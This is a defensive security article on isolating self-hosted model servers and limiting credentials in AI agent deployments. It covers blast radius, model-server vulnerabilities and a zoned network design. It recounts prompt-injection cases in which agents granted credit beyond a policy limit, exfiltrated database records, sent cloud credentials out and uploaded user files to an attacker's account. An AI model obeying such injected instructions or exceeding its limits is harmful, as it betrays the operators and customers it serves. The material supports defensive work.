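# Isolating self-hosted models and limiting model API credentials in agent deployments

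## How an agent deployment is built and how an intruder moves through it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to make some of its decisions and then acts on the model's output. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to a person, an agent can look up an order, edit a file or pay out money, because other software carries out the steps the model proposes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, describes agents as hybrids of conventional software and AI models. They have the weaknesses of both, since an intruder can exploit bugs in the software and the model's output depends on whatever text reaches it.

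### The parts of a deployment

The central part of an agent deployment is the agent runtime, the program that sends prompts to the model, reads its replies and carries out the tool calls they contain. A tool is a function the runtime can run at the model's request. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The application logic around the runtime consists of the business rules, user permissions, databases and tools that the organisation would need even without a model. The runtime also holds credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove it may use each of these systems.

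An agent handles each request in a loop. The runtime assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes that call with its own credential, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. The model only produces text, and the runtime carries out every action, such as querying a database.

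Organisations can host a model themselves or call a hosted model API. To self-host, they run a model server on hardware they control. A model server is software such as vLLM, SGLang or Ollama that loads a model's weights and answers requests. This adds a machine to the organisation's network, and an intruder who takes over that machine is already inside. With a hosted API, a provider runs the model and the runtime reaches it over the internet with a credential. In the simplest case, the credential is a static key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it until it expires or someone revokes it. The organisation doesn't need its own model server, but an intruder who copies the key can use it from anywhere.

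### Prompt injection

In both arrangements the runtime acts on text, and some of that text comes from strangers. Prompt injection is the insertion of instructions into text that a model processes, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the developer. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where an agent will find it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Databases can keep commands and data apart, so developers could fix that flaw at its root. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from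 all the text so far, and the post concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

Measurements support the pessimism, with some qualifications. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. The contest favoured the attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, and the researchers call their rates an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. But successes kept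 rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. A rate of 0.5% means about one success in 200 tries, which is a modest obstacle to someone who can send unlimited messages.

Those 13 models are no longer the newest, and Gray Swan has repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The problem remains unsolved. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

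An operator therefore has to plan as though any agent that reads untrusted text may already be under an attacker's control. David C writes that the worst outcome of a successful injection is the same as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads a stranger's email, for example, should be able to do only what the stranger could do. Few useful agents meet that standard, so operators need to know what a compromised agent can reach.

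### Lateral movement and blast radius

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from the first compromised system to others. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, lists two broad methods that matter here. An intruder can exploit a flaw in a service that the compromised machine can connect to, or use legitimate credentials, including stolen application access tokens. Using credentials may be stealthier because the activity looks like normal use.

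Blast radius is everything an intruder can reach or use after compromising one component. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls this the "blast area". The guide assumes that breaches will happen and recommends dividing systems into small zones to limit the damage. A security zone is a group of systems with the same trust level. The network denies traffic between zones unless a rule allows it.

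Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* explains that defenders keep inventories of assets, while an attacker lands on one asset and moves to others through the security relationships that connect them. Measuring the blast radius in an agent deployment therefore starts with drawing its assets and those relationships.

1. Draw every component as a node: the runtime, each tool, each database, the model server, each outside account.
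2. Draw an arrow from X to Y if X can connect to Y over the network, or if X holds a credential for Y.
3. Pick a component and mark it as fallen. Mark everything its arrows point to, then everything *their* arrows point to, and continue until nothing new appears.

The marked set is the blast radius of the chosen component. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on the security of agent interactions, cites the same definition of blast radius from graph theory, as all the resource nodes that a subject can access within a permission graph.

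*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) models this movement formally for ordinary office networks, using a graph that links users to the hosts (computers) they can access. The matrix A has a 1 in row i, column j if user i can access host j, and a 0 otherwise. An intruder on one host moves to the users who have access to it, then to every other host those users can access, and so on. Reachability is the fraction of all hosts the intruder eventually reaches. One round of this process corresponds to the matrix AᵀA, whose entry for two hosts counts the users who can access both, so the intruder spreads through shared access. The same holds for agents. If two agents use the same database password, an intruder who steals it from either one can use the database with the rights of both.

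The simple drawing overstates the damage where a component can connect to a service but has no password for it and the service has no flaw. An intruder can use a credential arrow at once, whereas a connection arrow gives only a chance to attack. The drawing also leaves out damage that travels as text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes injected instructions that spread when one compromised application publishes or stores poisoned data and another application's model later reads it, so a single injection can affect many victims. The drawing therefore also needs an arrow wherever one agent reads what another writes. The attack graphs in *ATAG* (2025) can represent an agent's internal states, tool use and memory updates, but methods this elaborate need far more information about the system than most operators have at the design stage.

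### A support agent on a flat network

In this example, a company's customers write to a support agent. Their tickets go into a ticket database, which also holds names, addresses and order histories. The agent runtime reads each new ticket, queries the model for the next action, writes a reply and, where appropriate, calls a refund tool. The refund tool is a small internal service that refunds customers from the company's account with a payment provider. The model runs on the company's own model server.

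In the flat version, all four programs share one internal network with no rules between them, and each can connect to the other three and to the internet. The runtime holds the database password and a token for the refund tool, which holds the credential for the payment account. The model server accepts requests from anyone on the network without a credential. Counting the payment account, there are five nodes, and the arrows lead from any of the four programs to all five, though the routes differ, as the table shows.

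| | If the agent runtime falls | If the model server falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket database | The intruder logs in with the runtime's password | The intruder can connect, but needs the password or a flaw |
| Refund tool | The intruder calls it with the runtime's token | The intruder can connect, but needs the token or a flaw |
| Payment account | The refund tool pays out on request | Exposed once the refund tool or the runtime falls |
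| Model server | The intruder can send it any request, or attack its software | Lost, along with the customer data in every prompt |
| Agent runtime | Lost, with every credential it holds | The intruder can attack it directly and can write the replies it acts on |

Compromising the runtime is worse than compromising the model server, because an intruder in the runtime can reach the customers' data and the company's money without a second break-in. The model server holds no credentials for the application, so what an intruder gains from it depends on finding another flaw or an exposed password. A flat network does nothing to stop that search, and model servers have weaknesses that make them a plausible place to start an attack.

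The runtime may also be the easier component to capture, because a customer can write to it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a customer-service agent running Gemini 3 Pro had a policy limit of $100 in store credit per incident. The testers planted a forged approval from a manager in the case notes and order metadata, and the agent granted $325. The intruder did not need to reach any other component. The credit tool accepted an amount above the limit, so the limit evidently depended on the model's compliance. A check inside the tool would have blocked the credit regardless of what the model requested.

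A 2025 demonstration shows how an intruder could get data out of the ticket database in much the same way. According to Willison (2025), the security firm General Analysis imagined a developer asking the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reached the database through a connector for Supabase, a hosted database service. The database had row-level security, rules that limit which records each user may see, but the agent's credential used a role that bypasses them. One ticket contained instructions that, according to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), directed the connector to pull private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could read.

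A deployment that uses a hosted model API has no model server, so an intruder has one fewer machine from which to attack the rest. However, the runtime holds a third credential, the API key. An intruder who takes over the runtime can copy the key and use it elsewhere until someone revokes it, even after the company has cleaned up the runtime.

In August 2025 an intruder stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a third-party AI chat agent for sales. Google's account of the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the intruder used them to export customer records, including support cases, from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The tokens also gave access to a few Google Workspace mailboxes, but only those whose owners had connected them to Drift. The intruder then searched the exported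 data for more secrets, such as Amazon Web Services keys and Snowflake tokens. CyberScoop quoted a Google analyst as saying that over 700 organisations were potentially affected.

At first, the intruder could reach only the systems for which Drift held a credential. But people paste passwords and keys into support cases, so the stolen records contained more credentials, and each one added an arrow to the graph that no architecture diagram showed. An operator who measures the blast radius of the support agent has to search the ticket database for secrets before trusting the result.

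### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official treatment of these risks so far. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The New Zealand centre, NCSC-NZ, dates it 1 May 2026.

The agencies warn that poor segmentation lets a compromise in one enclave "pivot laterally into others", and illustrate this with a hypothetical organisation whose support agent sorts customer tickets and calls backend tools for account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An intruder compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, the intruder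 can use sensitive account functions that should require a check on every request. Because the environment is poorly segmented, the intruder then moves to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, reads data without permission and manipulates payments. Checking permissions on each call would have protected the account functions, and segmentation would have kept the intruder away from billing, so the deployment needed both.

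The agencies note that agents prove their identity to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal when organisations keep them static, share them across several agents or protect them poorly. An intruder using a trusted agent's identity also leaves audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. The agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, and using just-in-time credentials, which a system issues when they are needed, for privileged or high-impact actions. In an appendix, they also advise organisations to replace static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to limit each permission to the exact resources, operations and period required.

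This advice is sound, but the agencies offer only scenarios and recommendations, with no tests of how much each control reduces the damage. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an agent with a refund tool and a database of customer addresses.

The guidance recommends separating high-risk agents into distinct domains and keeping them in enclaves without write access to logs. It treats the language model as a component of the agent and does not explain how to zone a model server, such as which systems may connect to it, whether it needs any egress (traffic leaving its zone), or which application data may share its host. The support company could put its refund and billing agents in separate domains, as the agencies advise, and still leave the model server on the same network as the ticket database.

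## How attackers get into self-hosted model servers

Besides running a model, the support company's model server accepts requests over the network, decodes the images in them, sometimes downloads those images itself, passes work between several processes or machines, and loads model files published by strangers. Researchers or criminals have found a way into such servers through each of these other tasks.

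Developers of model servers compete on speed, borrow code from one another, and mostly design for private networks where every machine is trusted. Many operators run the software on networks open to untrusted machines. Public catalogues give each security flaw a CVE number and usually a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counting as critical.

### Messages between the server's own processes

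In a typical model server, one process takes requests, a scheduler groups them into batches, and workers run the model on the GPUs. These processes exchange Python objects, which the sender turns into bytes and the receiver rebuilds, a step called deserialisation. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can carry instructions that run while the receiver rebuilds the object. Anyone who can send a pickle message to a process that deserialises it can therefore run code on that machine with the server program's permissions.

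In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickle messages over the network without checking who had sent them. They then found almost the same code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from project to project, and the vulnerable SGLang file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the library that carried the messages. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of them clearly on production model servers. The researchers demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but reported no criminal use.

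The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with JSON and msgpack, formats that carry only data. NVIDIA added a cryptographic check that rejects messages from anyone without a shared key. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine, although DigiconAsia notes that the old engine remains vulnerable. Oligo judged SGLang's fixes incomplete, and a vulnerability reported in 2026 supported that judgment. *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre, describes an optional backup feature that opened a ZeroMQ socket to the network and unpickled whatever arrived.

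Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter that blocked dangerous pickle contents, because the filter's list of forbidden items was incomplete. SGLang's maintainers had started moving to msgpack, a data-only format that needs no such list, but pickle was still the default.

An attacker can also reach internal messages without an open socket. Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose model server, passes messages to a helper process through shared memory, which any process on the machine can open if it knows the region's name. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that an oversized request produced an error message containing this name. Triton also lets clients name their own memory region for input and output, but it did not check that the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore submit the leaked name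 and read or rewrite the server's private messages. Wiz did not publish the remaining steps needed to run code. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw at 8.1 in *CVE-2025-23319* (2025).

### Addresses that the server fetches

Attackers can also exploit servers whose models accept images. A client can send an image's URL instead of the image, and the server downloads it. In server-side request forgery, the attacker sends the URL of something the server can reach but the attacker cannot, such as an internal database or administration page.

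The most valuable such address belongs to the cloud metadata service. The address is fixed and answers only requests from the virtual machine itself. Programs on the machine use the service to look up settings and, instead of storing a password, to collect temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role, the set of permissions its owner has granted it. But the older version of Amazon's service answers any plain web request from the machine, so one forged download can return working credentials.

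LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had this flaw. Its image loader fetched any address without checking whether it was internal, according to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The security company Sysdig set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server as a decoy. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came on 22 April 2026, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub listed the advisory in its main database. Nobody had published exploit code, but the advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check, and Sysdig argues that this is enough for a language model to write the exploit. Attackers may have had longer to prepare than the 12 hours suggest, because the maintainers had posted the advisory on the project's own page three days earlier.

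The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They first tried to get credentials from Amazon's metadata service. Later, they tested for Redis and MySQL databases on the same machine, checked whether the server could connect to the internet, and tried one of LMDeploy's administrative functions. The target was a decoy, so the record shows what the attacker was looking for but not what real victims lost.

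Sysdig's researchers consider IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, the most cost-effective defence. A program must first get a session token with a PUT request, so an image loader that can send only GET requests can't get one. IMDSv2 protects the cloud role but not the databases, which need their own passwords and firewall rules on the server's outgoing traffic.

In an agent deployment, an attacker may not need to connect to the model server directly. If a support agent passes image links from tickets to the model, any customer can choose an address for the server to fetch.

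Request forgery is a common weakness in model servers. One of the July flaws in SGLang allowed it and also let attackers read files on the server's disk. GreyNoise ran decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. These included a campaign that abused Ollama's model-download function to make servers contact the attackers' machines. vLLM lets operators list the domains from which it may load media. Its documentation also recommends disabling redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise redirect the server to a forbidden address.

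Decoding the picture carries risks as well. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes a flaw in vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1, in which an invalid image caused an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, and the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. Combined with a second flaw in a video and image library, it could lead to code execution. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a less damaging flaw from October 2026. In versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, a client without credentials could exhaust the server's memory through its support for one vision model, Nemotron-VL, causing an outage for any agent that depends on the server.

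### Control ports without a login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work, including model serving, across a cluster of machines. Its jobs interface has no login and runs any command a client submits. This flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and The Hacker News (2025) attributes the lack of a patch to a "long-standing design decision". Ray's developers expect users to isolate the cluster.

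*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes an attack campaign against Ray servers that the authors' company, Oligo, found in November 2025. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, up from a few thousand when Oligo first reported such attacks in March 2024. The count covers all exposed servers, including some decoys, and researchers have confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

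The attackers listed every live machine in a cluster and submitted a job to each one, so Ray's scheduler spread the malware for them. Moving between machines in a cluster like this requires no further vulnerability or stolen password. The attackers searched for Amazon credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners, and opened remote command sessions, one of which lasted 22 hours. To avoid notice, they limited the miners to about 60% of the processors and hid the GPU use from Ray's dashboard.

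Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, describes a newer case from November 2026. llama.cpp, a widely used engine for running models locally, has an optional component that shares a model's work between machines. A malformed request, sent without credentials, could make that component write outside its own memory.

vLLM's maintainers are candid about their own coordination traffic. In vLLM's *Security*, a documentation page for release 0.17.0, they call all communication between nodes, the machines that jointly run one model, "insecure by default" and tell operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. Some of this traffic uses PyTorch's distributed features, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. vLLM uses these features even on a single machine, and depending on the configuration PyTorch opens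 a port on every network interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, concerns a ZeroMQ socket that vLLM opened on all interfaces in every multi-node deployment, even those that never used it.

The maintainers also tell operators not to rely on vLLM's API key alone. The key protects only the addresses that begin with /v1, such as those for chat, text completion and embeddings. Other functions on the same port stay open to anyone who can connect:

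- /invocations runs the model just as the protected addresses do.
- /pause stops the model from generating text, and /scale_elastic_ep triggers scaling.
- /tokenize, /version and /load return text conversions, version details and load figures.
- /collective_rpc runs arbitrary calls inside the engine, but only if the operator has left a development mode on.

An operator who sets an API key and then tests the chat function without it will see the server refuse the request, and could easily but wrongly conclude that the whole server is protected. The recommended remedy is a reverse proxy, a separate server in front of vLLM that forwards requests only to URL paths on an approved list.

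SGLang had a worse version of this problem. One of the flaws CERT/CC listed in July made a status page reveal API keys if the operator had set only the administrator's key. If the operator had set no keys, two other functions let a stranger copy the model's weights.

### Model files that run code

Operators usually download open models from public repositories such as Hugging Face. A repository holds the model's weights and configuration files, and some also include Python code that the server needs to load the model. Because this code was written by a stranger, vLLM's trust_remote_code setting lets operators refuse to run it.

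For much of 2026, vLLM could run code from a model repository even when the operator had set it to refuse. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* describes a flaw in which vLLM loaded repository code without checking the setting. The code ran as the server started, so the attacker never needed to connect to it. Halo Security's *vLLM Dynamic Module Loading Vulnerability Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* gives what appears to be the same flaw a severity score of 9.8. NVD also lists two vLLM files that fixed the setting at "true", which allows the code, whatever the operator chose, from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0. In June 2026, NVD (2026) added a third flaw. A safety check used Python's "assert" statement, which Python skips in its optimised mode, so the check did not run for anyone using vLLM in that mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed it.

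Files that look like plain data can do the same harm. Chat models come with a template, which is text that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* explains that SGLang's function for ranking documents rendered this template without a sandbox, so code hidden in the template ran on the server. CERT/CC lists lateral movement and data theft among the possible results. Another SGLang flaw involved weight files: when the safe loading method failed, the server fell back to pickle.

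A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop a malicious model file, because the operator brings it inside the network. The attacker has to persuade someone to load that model, which is harder than scanning the internet for exposed servers. Operators can reduce the risk by approving models before anyone loads them and by testing new ones on a machine that holds nothing of value.

### Servers open to the internet

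Ollama, a popular tool for running models on local hardware, requires no credentials by default, but it is also not exposed to the internet by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. An operator who makes it reachable from another machine, perhaps so that an agent can use it, removes the only protection it had. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers on the public internet, in more than 130 countries.

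Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, reports that a stranger connected such a server to an automated hacking tool on 12 June 2026. The tool sent the model separate prompts to identify a target's software, match it to known flaws, write an exploit, and extract passwords from captured files. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the tool returned two days later. It also requested commercial models by name, including one of OpenAI's and one of Anthropic's, which suggests that its author had switched from a paid API to free capacity. All the targets were private systems used for practice. Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose, but using the server was theft either way.

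Other software is exposed without any action by the operator. CERT/CC found that SGLang's scheduler for image and video generation listened on all network interfaces by default and unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. With that default, an attacker could take over a server that had a public address and no firewall.

Attackers constantly scan for self-hosted model servers, which are easy to find because they use predictable ports. Decoys run by Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of probes from hundreds of addresses between February and June 2026. The probes only checked whether a server was running and which models it offered. In the mining campaign that Tom's Hardware covers, malware infected over 3,400 servers and used each one to scan for more. Most appeared to be running vulnerable versions of services such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a model gateway.

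### Patches

The table gives the versions and fixes for the main cases.

| Software and flaw | Affected versions | Severity | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM, pickle messages (CVE-2025-23254) | Before 0.18.2 | 8.8 | 0.18.2, 2025 | DigiconAsia |
| vLLM, pickle messages (CVE-2025-30165) | Older V0 engine | 8.0 | New default engine, May 2025 | Oligo Security, DigiconAsia |
| Triton, leaked memory name (CVE-2025-23319) | Before 25.07 | 8.1 | 25.07, August 2025 | Wiz, INCIBE |
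| LMDeploy, request forgery (CVE-2026-33626) | 0.12.2 and earlier | 7.5 | 0.12.3, available by 22 April 2026 | Sysdig, The Hacker News |
| Ray, jobs interface (CVE-2023-48022) | All | 9.8 | None | Lumelsky and Elbaz, The Hacker News |
| vLLM, repository code (CVE-2026-22807) | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | 9.8 | 0.14.0 | Halo Security |
| SGLang, chat template (CVE-2026-5760) | Before 0.5.11 | 9.8 | 0.5.11 | Wiz |
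| SGLang, backup socket (CVE-2026-14890) | No range given | 9.1 | None at publication, 16 July 2026 | CERT/CC |
| llama.cpp, work-sharing component (CVE-2026-137567) | b11450 to b12657 | 9.8 | b12658, 24 November 2026 | Faisal |

Scores are a poor guide to urgency. The LMDeploy flaw has the lowest score in the table, and an attacker was using it within days.

Prompt updates are necessary, but they cannot protect a server from flaws its developers have not fixed. CERT/CC has published at least 14 numbered flaws in SGLang during 2026, and it reported that the maintainers did not respond when it tried to coordinate with them in April and July. Operators who cannot patch can still restrict who connects. CERT/CC's interim advice in July was to keep the service away from untrusted networks, segment the network and switch off unused functions.

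### What the intruder holds afterwards

NEAR AI (2026), a company that sells access to open models, disclosed that an intruder had breached one of its model servers in November 2026 by exploiting a code-execution flaw in SGLang. The company deployed a fix and reported the flaw to the project, but it has not named the flaw or the affected versions (The Hacker News, *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents*, 2026).

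The intruder could have watched customers' requests on that server on 8 November, including those sent in a confidential mode. Confidential requests ran in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware-protected memory meant to keep them private even from NEAR AI. But SGLang has to read a prompt to answer it, so it runs inside the protected memory, and the intruder's code ran there too. Prompts in an agent deployment reveal especially much because each one includes every earlier tool result. Clark's team reconstructed the hacking tool's entire design from the prompts the tool sent to the exposed Ollama server. An intruder on the support company's server could likewise read the company's instructions, tool descriptions and customers' records from the prompts.

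The intruder also used the server's network access to reach an internal system behind a discontinued chat product and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder took chat history, settings and logs from 18 customers' agents on an older deployment, and the logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI revoked those keys, replaced all agent tokens and rotated its other credentials.

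Other intruders have wanted the hardware or the model. The Ray attackers looked for expensive GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. If a company has trained its own model, an intruder can copy the weights and keep them even after losing access to the server.

The server's cloud role can be more valuable to an attacker than either. Sysdig reports that GPU machines typically have broad permissions, covering stored models, training data and often other cloud accounts, so one set of stolen credentials can compromise the whole account. Because those credentials work from outside the server, a firewall around it won't stop an intruder who has already taken them.

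Wiz also lists control over the model's replies among an attacker's gains, and this matters most for agents. An intruder who controls the model server can write tool calls directly, without prompt injection. At the support company, they could order a refund, which would go through unless the tool itself blocked it.

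## Separating the model server from application logic

The support company's agent runtime only needs to send the model server a prompt and get text back. The company can therefore remove the model server's other connections on the flat network without changing what the agent does. It puts the model server in a security zone that accepts requests from one program and initiates no connections.

### Zones and permitted connections

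The company runs its programs on Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs over a group of machines and restarts them when they fail. Of the organisations that host generative models, 66% use Kubernetes to run them, according to a figure cited in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026). In Kubernetes, each machine is a node. Programs run in pods, which are groups of containers that share a network address, and pods are sorted into namespaces. The design has seven zones, and each zone that runs pods gets its own namespace.

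- Application logic holds the agent runtime and the ticket database.
- Tool execution holds the refund tool and a media fetcher, a small new program that downloads the pictures customers link to.
- The model gateway receives model requests from applications, checks them and forwards them to the model server. It serves only the company's own model, so it holds no provider keys.
- The model server zone holds vLLM with a small proxy in front of it.
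- The GPU links are the network that joins several GPU machines when a model is too large for one.
- The model file store holds the weights that the company has approved.
- Administration holds the job that imports new models and the access that staff use to change the system.

Tools run in a separate zone from the model server because some of them execute code that the model wrote. vLLM can run such tools itself. Its demonstration code interpreter executes the model's Python in a container that, by default, may be able to reach the internal network and the cloud metadata service. The company leaves this feature off.

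The table lists the connections the agent needs once a ticket has reached the database, and the network blocks all others. Mutual TLS, which appears in several rows, requires both ends of a connection to authenticate with certificates.

| From | To | Port | How the caller proves who it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Ticket database | TCP 5432 | Its own database account, limited to the ticket tables |
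| Agent runtime | Refund tool | TCP 443 | Mutual TLS |
| Agent runtime | Media fetcher | TCP 443 | Mutual TLS |
| Agent runtime | Model gateway | TCP 443 | Mutual TLS |
| Model gateway | Proxy in front of vLLM | TCP 8443 | Mutual TLS |
| GPU machine | GPU machines running the same model | All ports | No check, so the network must be isolated |
| GPU machine | Model file store | TCP 443 | The machine's cloud role, with read permission only |
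| Import job | Public model repository | TCP 443 | No credential, download only |
| Import job | Model file store | TCP 443 | Short-lived token with write permission |
| Refund tool | Payment provider | TCP 443 | The payment account's credential |
| Media fetcher | Public internet addresses | TCP 443 | No credential |
| Runtime, gateway, tools and import job | Internal DNS service | UDP and TCP 53 | No credential |
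| Staff devices | Kubernetes control interface | TCP 6443 | Personal account with a hardware key |

For the last row, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends that staff reach production systems only from managed devices with a verified hardware identity, so that a stolen password alone does not give access.

### Only the gateway calls the model server

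vLLM answers chat requests and administrative commands on the same port. A network rule that works with addresses and ports can't allow one and refuse the other. Among the commands that vLLM's API key does not protect is /update_weights, which can change the model's behaviour. The key has also failed on the functions it was meant to protect. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a flaw that let clients use the API without the key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, so an operator who relied on the key alone had no boundary at all.

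The proxy in front of vLLM runs in the same pod, accepts connections only from the gateway and forwards only requests to the chat path. vLLM listens on the pod's internal address, which other pods can't reach. An intruder who takes over the gateway can then send prompts to the model but can't pause it or replace its weights.

The gateway identifies the calling application, limits the size and number of requests, and removes options the agent doesn't need. One such option, n, sets how many alternative replies vLLM writes to a prompt. vLLM allows values up to 16,384 by default, and a very large value can exhaust the machine's memory. The support agent needs one reply, so the gateway rejects any value above 1.

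Operators should build both programs from established software, such as nginx or Envoy. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes two years of isolating its own agents. The widely used isolation software held up, and the component that failed was Anthropic's own custom-built proxy.

### No outgoing connections from the model server

A model server replies over connections that the gateway opens, so it has no reason to start one. The company therefore denies it all egress, including DNS, the service that translates names into addresses.

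This rule would have stopped most of what the intruders did after the break-ins described earlier, because both the attacker on Sysdig's decoy and NEAR AI's intruder used outgoing connections to look beyond the server. Network rules don't reliably block connections to databases on the same machine, so the company keeps other programs off the GPU machines.

The runtime also loses its direct route to the internet, which matters when an attacker has taken control of the agent through text alone. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's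 environment would work, such as egress controls that block the transfer regardless of the reason for it.

Data can still leak through an egress rule that allows one outside domain. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on a user's computer, needed access to Anthropic's own API to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic now treats each allowed domain as permission to use every function reachable there, and its new proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token.

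The refund tool has the same problem because an attacker can open an account with the same payment provider. Its outgoing connection should pass through a proxy that rejects any account except the company's.

### Model files and pictures

vLLM can download a model from a public repository when it starts, which requires internet access and, for some models, a token. In the zoned design the import job does the downloading, on a machine that holds nothing of value. It fetches one fixed version of the model, rejects pickle files and Python code, and loads the model once as a test. A member of staff reads the chat template. The job then records a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and copies the model to the store. The GPU machine mounts the store as a read-only directory, so the vLLM pod needs neither a network connection nor a token to read the weights.

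Keeping tokens off the server also prevents them from being copied to other machines when a model is spread over several. When vLLM uses the Ray framework to run such a model, it copies nearly all environment variables from the main process to the workers. Operators often keep tokens and cloud keys in these variables, though they can list any they don't want copied.

vLLM does need one directory it can write to. It saves compiled code in a cache and loads it again without checking whether anyone has changed it, and some of the cached formats can run code. If several servers shared a cache, an intruder on one could attack the others through it. Each server should therefore have a private cache that Kubernetes deletes with the pod, which also removes anything an intruder left there.

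Pictures need different handling because a support desk can't predict where its customers host them. This makes vLLM's list of permitted domains unsuitable. The media fetcher downloads the pictures so that the model server doesn't have to. Its network rule allows public addresses but blocks the company's private ranges and the metadata service, so a link to an internal system fails even if a public site redirects to it. The fetcher opens each picture, saves a fresh copy in a standard format and returns the copy to the runtime, which puts the picture itself in the prompt. The gateway rejects any request that still contains a picture link.

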